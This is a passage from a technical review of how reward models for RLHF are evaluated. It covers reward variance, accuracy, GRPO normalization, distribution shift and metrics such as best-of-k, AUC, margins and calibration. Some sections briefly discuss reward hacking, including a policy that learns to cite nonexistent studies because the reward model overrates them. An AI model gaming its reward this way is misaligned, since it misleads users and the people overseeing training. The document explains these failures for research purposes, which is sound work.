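where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the average runs over the training prompts. The factor $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its weights. With $c$ fixed, cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum training time ten times as long. For a tabular policy the power is −1/2 instead of −1/3, so the minimum becomes about 32 times as long. The bound applies to the gold reward and to the reward model's own score alike. It works in one direction only, since low variance rules out fast training but high variance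 doesn't guarantee it.

A uniformly small scale is a minor problem. The compressed model's scores are the evenly spaced model's scores divided by 30, so without a KL penalty, a developer could cancel the slowdown by multiplying the learning rate by 30. For this reason, Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A model like the one that singles out A is a harder problem, because it spreads its scores widely overall but gives similar scores to the responses that the policy writes.

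The next theorem compares a perfect ranking with a nearly useless one. For any tabular starting policy and any length of time $T$, there are two reward models $r$ and $r'$ such that

$$\mathrm{acc}(r)=1,\quad t_\gamma(r)\ge \text{const}\cdot T \qquad\text{while}\qquad \mathrm{acc}(r')\le \frac{2}{|\mathcal Y|},\quad t_\gamma(r') = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*)}\right)$$

Here $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible responses, and $y^*$ is one whose gold reward exceeds the policy's starting average by more than $\gamma$. The proof constructs both reward models. The accurate one ranks all responses correctly, but its scores lie in the narrow range from 0 to $1/T$. The inaccurate one gives $y^*$ a score of 1 and gives all other responses low scores in reverse order. It can correctly order only pairs that include $y^*$, which make up at most three of the six pairs for four responses and one in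 500,000 pairs for a million responses. But it still raises the gold reward because it pushes the policy strongly toward $y^*$, which is an excellent response.

The full version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so a 90% accurate reward model can train a policy far more slowly than a 60% accurate one, or far faster. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine the speed of training, but the theorem doesn't imply that accurate models tend to be slow. The theorem is also weaker than it looks for real text, because the bound of $1/\pi_0(y^*)$ can be enormous. A policy may often give a certain explanation and still have only a tiny chance of writing any one 100-word version of it.

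Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. They construct reward models $r$ and $r'$ and two families of tabular policies, $\Pi$ and $\Pi'$, that all start with the same average gold reward:

$$\pi_0\in\Pi:\; t_\gamma(r)=O(1),\; t_\gamma(r')\ \text{arbitrarily large} \qquad \pi_0\in\Pi':\; t_\gamma(r')=O(1),\; t_\gamma(r)\ \text{arbitrarily large}$$

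Suppose two answers about the Moon are equally good, but one explains its rotation in words and the other tells the reader to walk around a chair while always facing it. One reward model gives 1 to the explanation in words and −1 to everything else, and another gives 1 to the chair answer and −1 to everything else. A policy that often explains things in words but never suggests experiments gets a steady signal from the first model and almost none from the second. This may be one cause of the lineage effect. If it happens in practice, no single leaderboard can rank reward models correctly for every policy.

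The proofs simplify training by assuming an infinitely small learning rate and exact gradients. An exact gradient averages over every response the policy could write, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The results about accuracy and about different starting policies hold for tabular policies, which cannot generalize, so a reward for one polite answer teaches the policy nothing about another. All three theorems concern the time needed to reach a given improvement, which matters most early in training.

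### A perfect ranking that trained slowly

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, an open model, with RLOO. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They then trained five reward models on pairs of responses that ArmoRM had labeled. The pairs came from the starting policy for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, depending on the reward model. The remaining prompts kept their responses from the UltraFeedback dataset.

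They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This changes no rankings, so the model is perfectly accurate, but it leaves almost no spread in the scores on those prompts. For comparison, they also trained a policy on ArmoRM's unmodified scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
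| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

To put the models on one scale, the team divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses, ten for each of 500 prompts. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of a model's score variation that is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts and gives the policy no information about which response to reinforce. About three quarters of the variation in ArmoRM's scores is between prompts.

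The artificial model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. More surprisingly, training on the gold reward itself was not the fastest way to increase it. In the first couple of epochs, a less accurate reward model raised it more. (Each epoch covered half of the training prompts.)

After one epoch, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.834 with the gain in gold reward across the six reward models. The correlation was −0.507 for off-policy accuracy and −0.283 for on-policy accuracy. The best predictor, at 0.940, was the average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy averaged over off-policy and on-policy pairs. Variance correlated more strongly with the gain in the reward used for training (0.982) than with the gain in gold reward, because training can raise the reward it uses just as easily when that reward is inaccurate.

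The negative correlations for accuracy depend heavily on the artificial reward model, which the researchers designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Training with it was almost certain to be slow, because it gave the policy almost nothing to learn from on half the prompts. The experiment shows that the mechanism in the theorem works in a real language model, but not how often it affects training with ordinary reward models.

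The five ordinary models in the table can't be used to separate the effects of variance and on-policy accuracy, because the two have a correlation of 0.999 and rank the models in the same order. Off-policy accuracy gives almost the reverse order. The model trained without any of the policy's responses ranks first among the five on off-policy pairs and last on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. In practice, the experiment therefore supports testing reward models on the policy's own responses as much as it supports measuring variance. The simulations by Wen and colleagues showed no consistent benefit from on-policy testing, but their ten reward models were much more closely related.

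Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, in four versions. The correlations with the gain in gold reward after one epoch were mostly weaker.

| Version | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, another gold reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.732 |
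| Pythia-1B, another way of scaling the scores | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.033 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.259 | 0.050 | −0.507 | 0.286 |

The headline figure of 0.834 is the highest of the five, and in one version on-policy accuracy did better than variance. The average of variance and accuracy did better than either alone in every version, though only barely in the last, where the five ordinary reward models had similar variances. Each correlation is computed from six reward models, so none is precise. The average also gives equal weight to two quantities on unrelated scales, for no theoretical reason.

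### Four public reward models

A second set of experiments used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train six policies for two epochs each. Two policies were based on Pythia and four on Llama 3.2. "SFT" marks policies the researchers first fine-tuned on example answers, and "Instruct" marks Meta's finished versions. The table gives the gain in gold reward, averaged over three runs.

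| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (RewardBench 90.9) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (RewardBench 88.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (RewardBench 74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (RewardBench 65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
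| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Razin and colleagues emphasize that no reward model was best for every policy, as their theory predicts. But RewardBench was still a reasonable guide. Of the four reward models, the one it ranked highest produced the largest gain for four of the six policies, and the one it ranked lowest produced the smallest gain for four. Some differences are too small to interpret. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the four gains differ by at most 0.008, which is about how much results vary between runs.

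Reward variance would have been a worse guide. For all six policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and its own scores rose the most. Little of that rise carried over to the gold reward, because RM-Gemma-2B ranked only 64 to 68% of the policies' response pairs correctly, compared with 70 to 76% for the other three reward models. High variance makes the policy move quickly toward responses the reward model scores highly, so it helps only if the reward model is accurate enough.

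### Mediocre answers that hold a policy back

An accurate reward model can slow training even when its variance is high. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, describes how this happens. A response's influence on the policy is its probability times its advantage, so a mediocre response that the policy generates often can have more influence than an excellent one that it generates rarely.

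In the Moon example, suppose a policy writes A 1% of the time and each of the other answers 33% of the time, and trains with the evenly spaced reward model. A's logit rises with a strength of 0.012 and B's with 0.19, so the policy first learns to write B, the rambling answer. As it writes B more often, its responses differ less in score and the gradient weakens. The policy can then spend a long time writing B before it learns to favor A.

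In a controlled experiment, the researchers gave the best response a gold reward of 1, a mediocre response 0.8 and all the others −1. A policy trained on these rewards first settled on the mediocre response and stalled there. When they introduced an error by lowering the mediocre response's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best one. They prove that the time this saves can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that raising one response's probability doesn't directly affect the others' logits. If the best and mediocre responses are similar, as two correct explanations would be, learning one can help with the other, and the delay may disappear.

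The researchers saw the same effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two extra rules, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each rule followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one rule was noticeably easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only that rule with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. Exceptions included cases where the policy learned both rules quickly with partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

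### Whether GRPO removes the problem

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would largely remove the effect of reward variance for the artificial reward model. The division cancels the factor of 0.001, so GRPO would update the policy just as it would with the gold reward, as long as the KL penalty stays outside the division.

Razin and colleagues did not test this. They ran GRPO only with the four public reward models, on three policies of about 1 billion parameters, and sampled two responses per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores, so a gap of 0.001 counts as much as a gap of 2.

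Even so, the best reward model still varied with the policy. On Pythia-1B, training with GRM-Gemma-2-2B raised the gold reward by 0.131, compared with only 0.067 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRM-Llama did slightly better, with a gain of 0.159 compared with 0.150. The spread of the scores can hardly explain the Pythia result, since the division had removed it. On-policy accuracy can't explain it either, because both models ranked 70.0% of Pythia's response pairs correctly. Perhaps they made different mistakes, and GRM-Llama's did more damage to this policy. The GRPO runs support the claim that reward models suit some policies better than others, but not the claim that variance is the reason.

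Later work suggests that the division often replaces a weak signal with a noisy one. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as true quality plus random noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 on two prompts, while true quality has a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the first and 0.1 among responses to the second. Noise then makes up 8% of the variance in scores on the first prompt and 90% on the second. The second prompt would influence the policy much less than the first without the division, which gives them equal influence even though most of what the policy learns from the second is noise.

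The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a Bradley–Terry reward model, with and without the division. With the division, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 48.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 61.1% on creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard. Without it, the results were 52.6% and 68.1%. GPT-4o judged both tests, and the uncertainty ranges for creative writing overlap slightly. The division made little difference in mathematics, where an exact checker gave each answer 0 or 1.

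*RAGEN-2* (2026) puts a number on the noise. With the division, the average squared error in the estimated gradient is at least proportional to

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{\mathrm{Var}[r(x,y)]}$$

where $K$ is the number of responses per prompt and $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the noise. If the reward variance falls to a hundredth while the noise stays the same, this minimum error becomes a hundred times as large. Sampling more responses reduces it, but at a matching cost in computation. The theorems of Razin and colleagues leave this cost out because they assume exact gradients. The researchers do mention it when they discuss the simplest remedy for low variance, which is to multiply all the scores by a constant. In their preliminary experiments, this did not change the trends.

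Removing the division isn't always an improvement. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that a prompt's reward variance indicates how abruptly the gradient changes as the policy moves, so the division shortens the steps where long ones would be risky. Under its assumptions, GRPO reaches good policies faster with the division than without it. *GDPO* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format. Removing the division reduced the share of outputs with the correct format after training from 76% to zero, but reduced accuracy by only about one point.

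The division can't help when every response in a group gets the same score. The advantages are then 0 divided by 0, and *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard implementations set them to zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Such ties can easily happen when a judge gives whole-number grades. When small differences in score reflect real differences in quality, as they do in the artificial model, GRPO recovers a signal that RLOO would barely use, but it amplifies the error when the differences are mostly error.

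### Why low error may not protect the policy

Accuracy becomes more important as training continues. Razin and colleagues found that when they trained policies on imperfect reward models, the gold reward leveled off sooner than when they trained on the gold reward itself, and it could then fall. Policies trained with more accurate models also usually reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. Since developers often train for only a few epochs, a policy trained with a less accurate model that has higher reward variance may still have the higher gold reward when they stop.

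Even very low error on test data doesn't guarantee a good policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) state this in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret." Regret is how much worse the trained policy is than the best policy that training on the true reward could have produced.

The reason is that training changes which responses matter. Let $D$ be the distribution of responses in the test data, $e(y)$ the reward model's error on response $y$, and $w(y) = \pi(y)/D(y)$ how much more often the trained policy writes $y$ than it appears in the data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

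$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_G]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}[w^2]}\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}[e^2]}$$

The left side is how far the reward model misjudges the trained policy. On the right, the first factor depends on how training changes the policy, and the second is the typical error on the test data, which a benchmark can estimate. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound with the same two quantities. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret in a similar way and notes that the factor for the shift in responses can be arbitrarily large even when all the scores are bounded.

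Suppose one response in 10,000 cites a study that does not exist. Its true reward is −1, but the reward model gives it 1 and scores everything else perfectly. The typical error is only 0.02. But if the policy learns to invent a study every time, the first factor is 100 and the reward model overrates the policy by 2 points, the largest error possible on this scale. A lower test error wouldn't rule this out, because a rarer flaw could lead to an equally large error. A low test error protects the policy only if the test data contain enough of every kind of response that training might make common.

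A KL penalty limits the shift only slightly at common settings. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the probability of one response relative to another can grow by a factor of up to $e^{40}$, or about $10^{17}$.

Best-of-n has a much lower limit because it can't make any response more than n times as probable. If the test data are the policy's own responses, the first factor is at most $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$, which is 2.9 for n = 16 and 22 for n = 1,000. In the example, best-of-16 would return an invented study at most 0.16% of the time.

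The spread of the scores doesn't matter for best-of-n either. Razin and colleagues prove that perfect accuracy is enough there. In any batch of n responses, a perfectly accurate model gives its highest score to the response with the highest gold reward, so no other reward model can do better on average, whatever the policy or n. Best-of-n using the artificial reward model that trained Pythia so slowly would have picked answers as good as those picked using the gold reward.

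## Which metric predicts best: pairwise accuracy, best-of-k, margins or calibration

Benchmarks differ in how they count an evaluator's mistakes, so the same evaluator can have respectable pairwise accuracy and very poor best-of-4 accuracy. Which metric better predicts the trained policy's quality depends on how the developer will use the scores.

### Counting pairs and counting winners

Let $y^+$ be a correct response to prompt $x$ and $y^-$ a wrong one. Over $N$ such pairs,

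$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. This formula ignores the distance between the two scores, and it treats a mistake at the top of a ranking like a mistake at the bottom. Best-of-4 accuracy compares the correct response with the highest-scoring of three wrong ones. Over $M$ prompts,

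$$\text{best-of-4 accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_j,y_j^+) > \max_k r(x_j,y_{jk}^-)\big]$$

Best-of-k accuracy ignores how responses are ranked below first place. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to different preferences, reports both pairwise and best-of-k accuracy, and points out that best-of-k is stricter because a single ranking error fails the whole prompt.

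Suppose each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. Evaluator A ranks the correct response first on 60% of prompts and last on the other 40%, so its pairwise and best-of-4 accuracies are both 60%. Evaluator B always ranks the correct response second. It ranks the correct response above two of the three incorrect ones on every prompt, for a pairwise accuracy of 67%, but its best-of-4 accuracy is zero.

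| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 60% | 67% |
| Best-of-4 accuracy | 60% | 0% |
| Prompts on which best-of-4 sampling returns the correct response | 60% | 0% |
| DPO pairs in the right order | 60% | 0% |
| DPO pairs in the wrong order | 13% | 33% |
| Average advantage of the correct response, with ranks as rewards | +0.10 | +0.17 |

The DPO figures assume that the top-ranked response is "chosen" and a random one of the other three is "rejected". The remaining pairs contain two wrong responses. A is far better for both DPO and best-of-n, as best-of-4 accuracy would predict, and B is worse than picking at random.

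The last row describes online training in which the four ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0, as in a judge's tournament. The correct response's reward is then the share of wrong responses it beats, so its average reward equals the pairwise accuracy, and B reinforces the correct response more strongly. B's advantage may not last, because B always gives the highest reward to a wrong response. If those responses are wrong in unrelated ways, no single flaw is consistently reinforced, but if they share a flaw, such as a confident tone, the policy will learn the flaw faster than it learns to be correct.

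An evaluator as lopsided as B is unlikely. When each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, an evaluator with pairwise accuracy $p$ has a best-of-4 accuracy between $3p-2$ and $p$. That range is 0 to 67% for B, but only 70 to 90% for an evaluator that gets 90% of pairs right. The two metrics can therefore differ more for weak evaluators than for strong ones. In practice they often agree. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compared three ways of training a reward model on labels from a weaker model, and both metrics ranked them in the same order.

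Judges that give whole-number ratings raise a further problem, because they often rate several responses the same. When the correct response ties for first place, Malik and colleagues give it an equal share of one point, so a four-way tie earns a quarter. A judge that gives all four responses 7 out of 10 therefore scores 25%, the same as one that ranks at random. In GRPO, however, the constant judge would provide no training signal, while the random one would push the policy in random directions.

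### Best-of-k curves and the area under the ROC curve

Best-of-4 accuracy fixes the number of candidates. Frick and colleagues vary it from 1 to 32 and plot

$$\text{score}(k) = \mathbb{E}_{S_k}\Big[g\big(\arg\max_{y\in S_k} r(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

where $S_k$ is a random sample of $k$ responses to the same prompt and $g$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. They summarize each curve by its maximum and by its end score, at $k=32$. The maximum ignores any decline after the peak, and the end score doesn't reveal whether there was a higher peak earlier. A third summary, averaged over all values of $k$, is how often the evaluator picks a wrong response when the sample contains a correct one.

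The maximum and the end score can give very different impressions. These are averages over five tests, with Claude 3 Haiku's responses as the candidates:

| Evaluator | Maximum | End score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 63.3% | 60.5% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 58.6% | 57.0% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 56.5% | 46.2% |
| Preference for longer responses | 46.7% | 35.5% |

The two InternLM2 models are two points apart at their peaks and almost eleven points apart at 32 responses, so a developer who draws only a few responses would hardly notice the difference. Frick and colleagues consider the shift from best-of-32 comparable to the shift from PPO. That seems optimistic, since best-of-32 moves a policy by at most 2.5 nats and PPO runs often go much further.

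When every response is either right or wrong, another option is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct response outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Unlike pairwise accuracy, AUC also compares responses to different prompts. Suppose a reward model scores the right answer 9 and the wrong answer 8 on an easy question, and scores them 2 and 1 on a hard question. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%, but its AUC is 75%, because the right answer to the hard question scores below the wrong answer to the easy one.

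That lower figure is misleading for best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt. Bradley–Terry training also doesn't fix the level of scores across prompts. Frick and colleagues therefore rescale the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1 before they compute the AUC. *DDO-RM* (2026), which uses AUC to compare training methods, pools all the chosen and rejected scores without rescaling them, so AUC figures from different papers may measure different things.

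### Margins and the Ties score

The *margin* of a pair is the score of the better response minus the score of the worse one. The mean margin is

$$\bar m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

A reward model's mean margin is of little use without a common scale, since multiplying every score by ten multiplies the mean margin by ten. It can also hide frequent mistakes. A reward model that is right by 10 points on one pair and wrong by 1 point on four others has a mean margin of +1.2 and an accuracy of 20%.

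Benchmarks also rarely have labels for how large a margin should be. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that if comparisons are the only evidence of quality, there may be no meaningful true score beyond the order they imply. The Bradley–Terry formula ties each margin to a probability, but large margins are hard to measure from votes. With a margin of 5, about seven votes in 1,000 should go to the worse response, and with a margin of 6, two or three. Distinguishing the two takes thousands of votes on the same kind of pair.

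Margins can't affect best-of-n, DPO on unfiltered pairs, or online training with tournament ranks, because these use only the order of the responses. They do affect DPO when the developer keeps only pairs with a large score gap. When *WildReward* (2026) discarded RM-Bench pairs with a margin below 0.2, about half remained, and the reward model ranked 87% of those correctly. In RLOO and PPO, margins determine how strongly each response changes the policy and the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty. GRPO removes the overall scale of the scores but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so a single outlying score still dominates its group.

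The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests these proportions. Its prompts have several correct answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow." The score combines two conditions:

$$\min r(\text{correct}) > \max r(\text{wrong})$$

$$\min r(\text{correct}) - \max r(\text{wrong}) \;>\; \max r(\text{correct}) - \min r(\text{correct})$$

The first requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one. The second requires the gap between correct and wrong answers to be larger than the spread among the correct ones. As an example, two reward models score a policy that gives four answers equally often. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the mean score of the four.

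| Answer | Even-handed model: score | Advantage | Opinionated model: score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.0 | +1.0 | 8.0 | +4.0 |
| Green | 4.6 | +0.6 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Blue | 4.4 | +0.4 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Brown | 2.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

Both models rank every correct answer above the wrong one, and best-of-4 returns "red" with either. Only the even-handed model meets the second condition. In online training, the opinionated model would push the policy away from "green" and "blue" even though both are correct, and almost as hard away from "blue" as from "brown".

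Malik and colleagues included the Ties domain with this problem in mind, but they offer no direct evidence that it predicts the results of training. Its weaker correlation with best-of-16 results is unsurprising, because Ties depends partly on the size of scores and best-of-16 depends only on their order. For PPO, the reward model's lineage also affects the results, which makes it hard to isolate what Ties predicts. With the same training data, their best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 76.4 on Ties, and the best built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scores 60.6, yet the Llama-based reward models produced worse policies.

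### Calibration

An evaluator is calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies. For a reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula turns each margin into a probability $p_i$ that one particular response in the pair is the better one. If $o_i$ is 1 when that response really is better and 0 when it isn't, the *Brier score* is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A prediction made with 90% confidence costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts pairs into $K$ bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

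$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{K}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of pairs in bin $b$. ECE ignores whether the evaluator can tell good responses from bad ones. An evaluator that flips a coin for every pair and reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE of 0. Its Brier score, 0.25, at least shows that it knows nothing.

Multiplying all scores by a positive constant also changes ECE, but not the ranking. A developer can therefore lower ECE without improving the evaluator's judgment. *WildReward* uses half of its test data to fit two constants that turn margins into probabilities, then reports an ECE below 3% on the other half. This is a sensible way to get usable probabilities, but the low ECE is partly a result of the fitting.

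In a simulation by Wen and colleagues, where ten reward models took turns as the gold standard, expected calibration error (ECE) correlated only weakly with the gain in gold reward. The Spearman correlation was 0.173 for best-of-n and 0.063 for PPO. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the absolute size of the scores had less chance to affect the results than in many real training runs.

*SWE-RM* (2025) has similar results for selection. It describes a reward model that judges software fixes without running them, and compares seven mixtures of training data in two settings. The Pearson correlation between AUC and the success rate of the fix chosen from 32 candidates, calculated from the paper's published results, is 0.81 in one setting and 0.82 in the other. For ECE, the correlations are 0.09 and 0.01. The samples are small, and the success rates span less than three points in each setting.

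Another comparison in the same study is less favorable to AUC. The finished reward model barely beats an older one on AUC (0.783 against 0.776), but the candidates it chooses succeed 62.0% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the older model. AUC covers the whole ranking, so it can miss an improvement at the top. The newer model is also much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.051 instead of 0.223, but calibration can't explain its better choices, because rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the same candidate on top.

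Calibration is more likely to matter in online training, which uses the scores themselves. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with rewards from a judge with well-calibrated probabilities. The average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy didn't find answers that the judge systematically overrated. A less calibrated judge undervalued correct answers about twice as much.

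The calibrated judge was also better at ranking, so any improvement in the policy is hard to attribute to calibration alone. In groups where chance would put the correct answer first 12.5% of the time, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the other judge 52.3%. Even with both advantages, the better reward translated only partly into a better policy.

### Metrics over five responses

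Wen and colleagues also compared ranking metrics, using five responses to each prompt. Five responses make ten pairs, so pairwise accuracy has more to work with than in a benchmark with one pair per prompt. Their best-of-5 metric measures how much of the possible improvement the top pick delivers:

$$\text{best-of-5} = \frac{r_G(\text{pick})-\bar r_G}{\max r_G-\bar r_G}$$

where $r_G$ is the gold reward and $\bar r_G$ its average over the five responses. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with the gain in gold reward.

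| Metric | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy on all ten pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Reciprocal of the pick's true rank | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| Spearman correlation with the gold scores | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 | 0.688 |

The metrics based on five responses all did slightly better than single pairs but differed little from one another. Part of the benefit is that the correlation is more stable. When the researchers drew new test responses, its standard deviation was about 0.04 for single pairs and less than 0.02 for accuracy on all ten pairs. The choice of test responses mattered more than the choice of metric, at least for best-of-n. Plain accuracy on RewardBench's original pairs had a correlation of 0.753, higher than any metric in the table.

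The metrics may agree so closely because the ten reward models differed only in how many randomly flipped labels were in their training data. Random label noise tends to spread mistakes over the whole ranking, so a reward model that gets more pairs right also tends to pick a better top response. Cases like A and B, where mistakes cluster at particular ranks, would make the metrics disagree more.

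The metric with the highest correlations has a serious flaw as a benchmark score. Chatterjee's ξ orders the responses by gold reward and adds up how much the evaluator's rank jumps from each response to the next:

$$\xi = 1-\frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}|R_{i+1}-R_i|}{N^2-1}$$

For five responses in perfect order, every jump is 1 and ξ is 0.5. Exactly reversing the order gives the same jumps and the same ξ. None of the ten reward models in the simulation ranked responses backward, so this flaw did no harm there. On a public leaderboard, though, ξ could give the highest score to a reward model trained on swapped labels.

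Wen and colleagues tested whether a benchmark with a fixed total number of responses should have more prompts or more responses per prompt. Adding responses per prompt usually strengthened the correlation between benchmark scores and policy quality more than adding prompts did. This benefit shrank as the test grew, and enlarging the test beyond roughly 5,500 total responses improved the correlation little.

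Collecting more responses per prompt helps less when the number of human comparisons is limited. Ranking five responses takes about seven comparisons, so 7,000 comparisons can label either 7,000 pairs or 1,000 sets of five. Wen and colleagues simulated annotators who made more mistakes when two responses were close in quality, and used their verdicts to rank each set. With the number of comparisons fixed, more responses per prompt still helped predict best-of-n results, though the benefit faded quickly when that number was small. They found no significant advantage for PPO. Many responses per prompt are therefore easier to justify in a benchmark with an answer key, where labels cost almost nothing, than in one that relies on human votes.

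### Which metrics predicted human votes

Frick and colleagues compared metrics with Chatbot Arena visitors' votes on nine policies trained with DPO. They calculated some metrics from individual verdicts and others from rankings of the 20 chatbots whose responses appear in PPE's human preference half. Here the Brier score is a ranking metric because it measures confidence about which chatbot is better. The correlations below, calculated from the published scores, are Pearson correlations with the policies' Arena scores.

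| Metric | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Human votes | 0.71 |
| AUC | Correct and incorrect answers | 0.63 |
| Pairwise accuracy | Correct and incorrect answers | 0.60 |
| Best-of-k, maximum | Correct and incorrect answers | 0.53 |
| Best-of-k, end score | Correct and incorrect answers | 0.45 |
| Match with each chatbot's win rates | Human votes | 0.33 |
| Brier score (sign reversed, so that higher is better) | Human votes | 0.06 |
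| Spearman correlation with the true chatbot ranking | Human votes | −0.05 |

With only nine policies, the order of the first five rows could easily change if the experiment were repeated. The contrast between pairwise accuracy and the chatbot rankings is much larger. Frick and colleagues attribute this contrast to granularity, because DPO learns from individual pairs and accuracy is also measured on individual pairs.

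The weak showing of the best-of-k metrics is harder to interpret. Frick and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the curves may be of little use for DPO, which trains on fixed responses, and more useful for methods with a greater risk of overoptimization. But their DPO recipe always used the top-ranked of 16 responses as the chosen one, so the ability to find the best of many should have mattered. A more likely reason for the weak showing is that responses in the best-of-k data are graded on correctness, while Arena visitors also vote for other qualities.

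An evaluator's scores in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues split the human votes into six overlapping categories (hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and pairs of similar responses) and put the category scores on a common scale. When they used a value near the bottom of each evaluator's six scores instead of the average, the correlation for accuracy rose to 0.80. Nearly every other metric also improved when they gave more weight to the weak categories.

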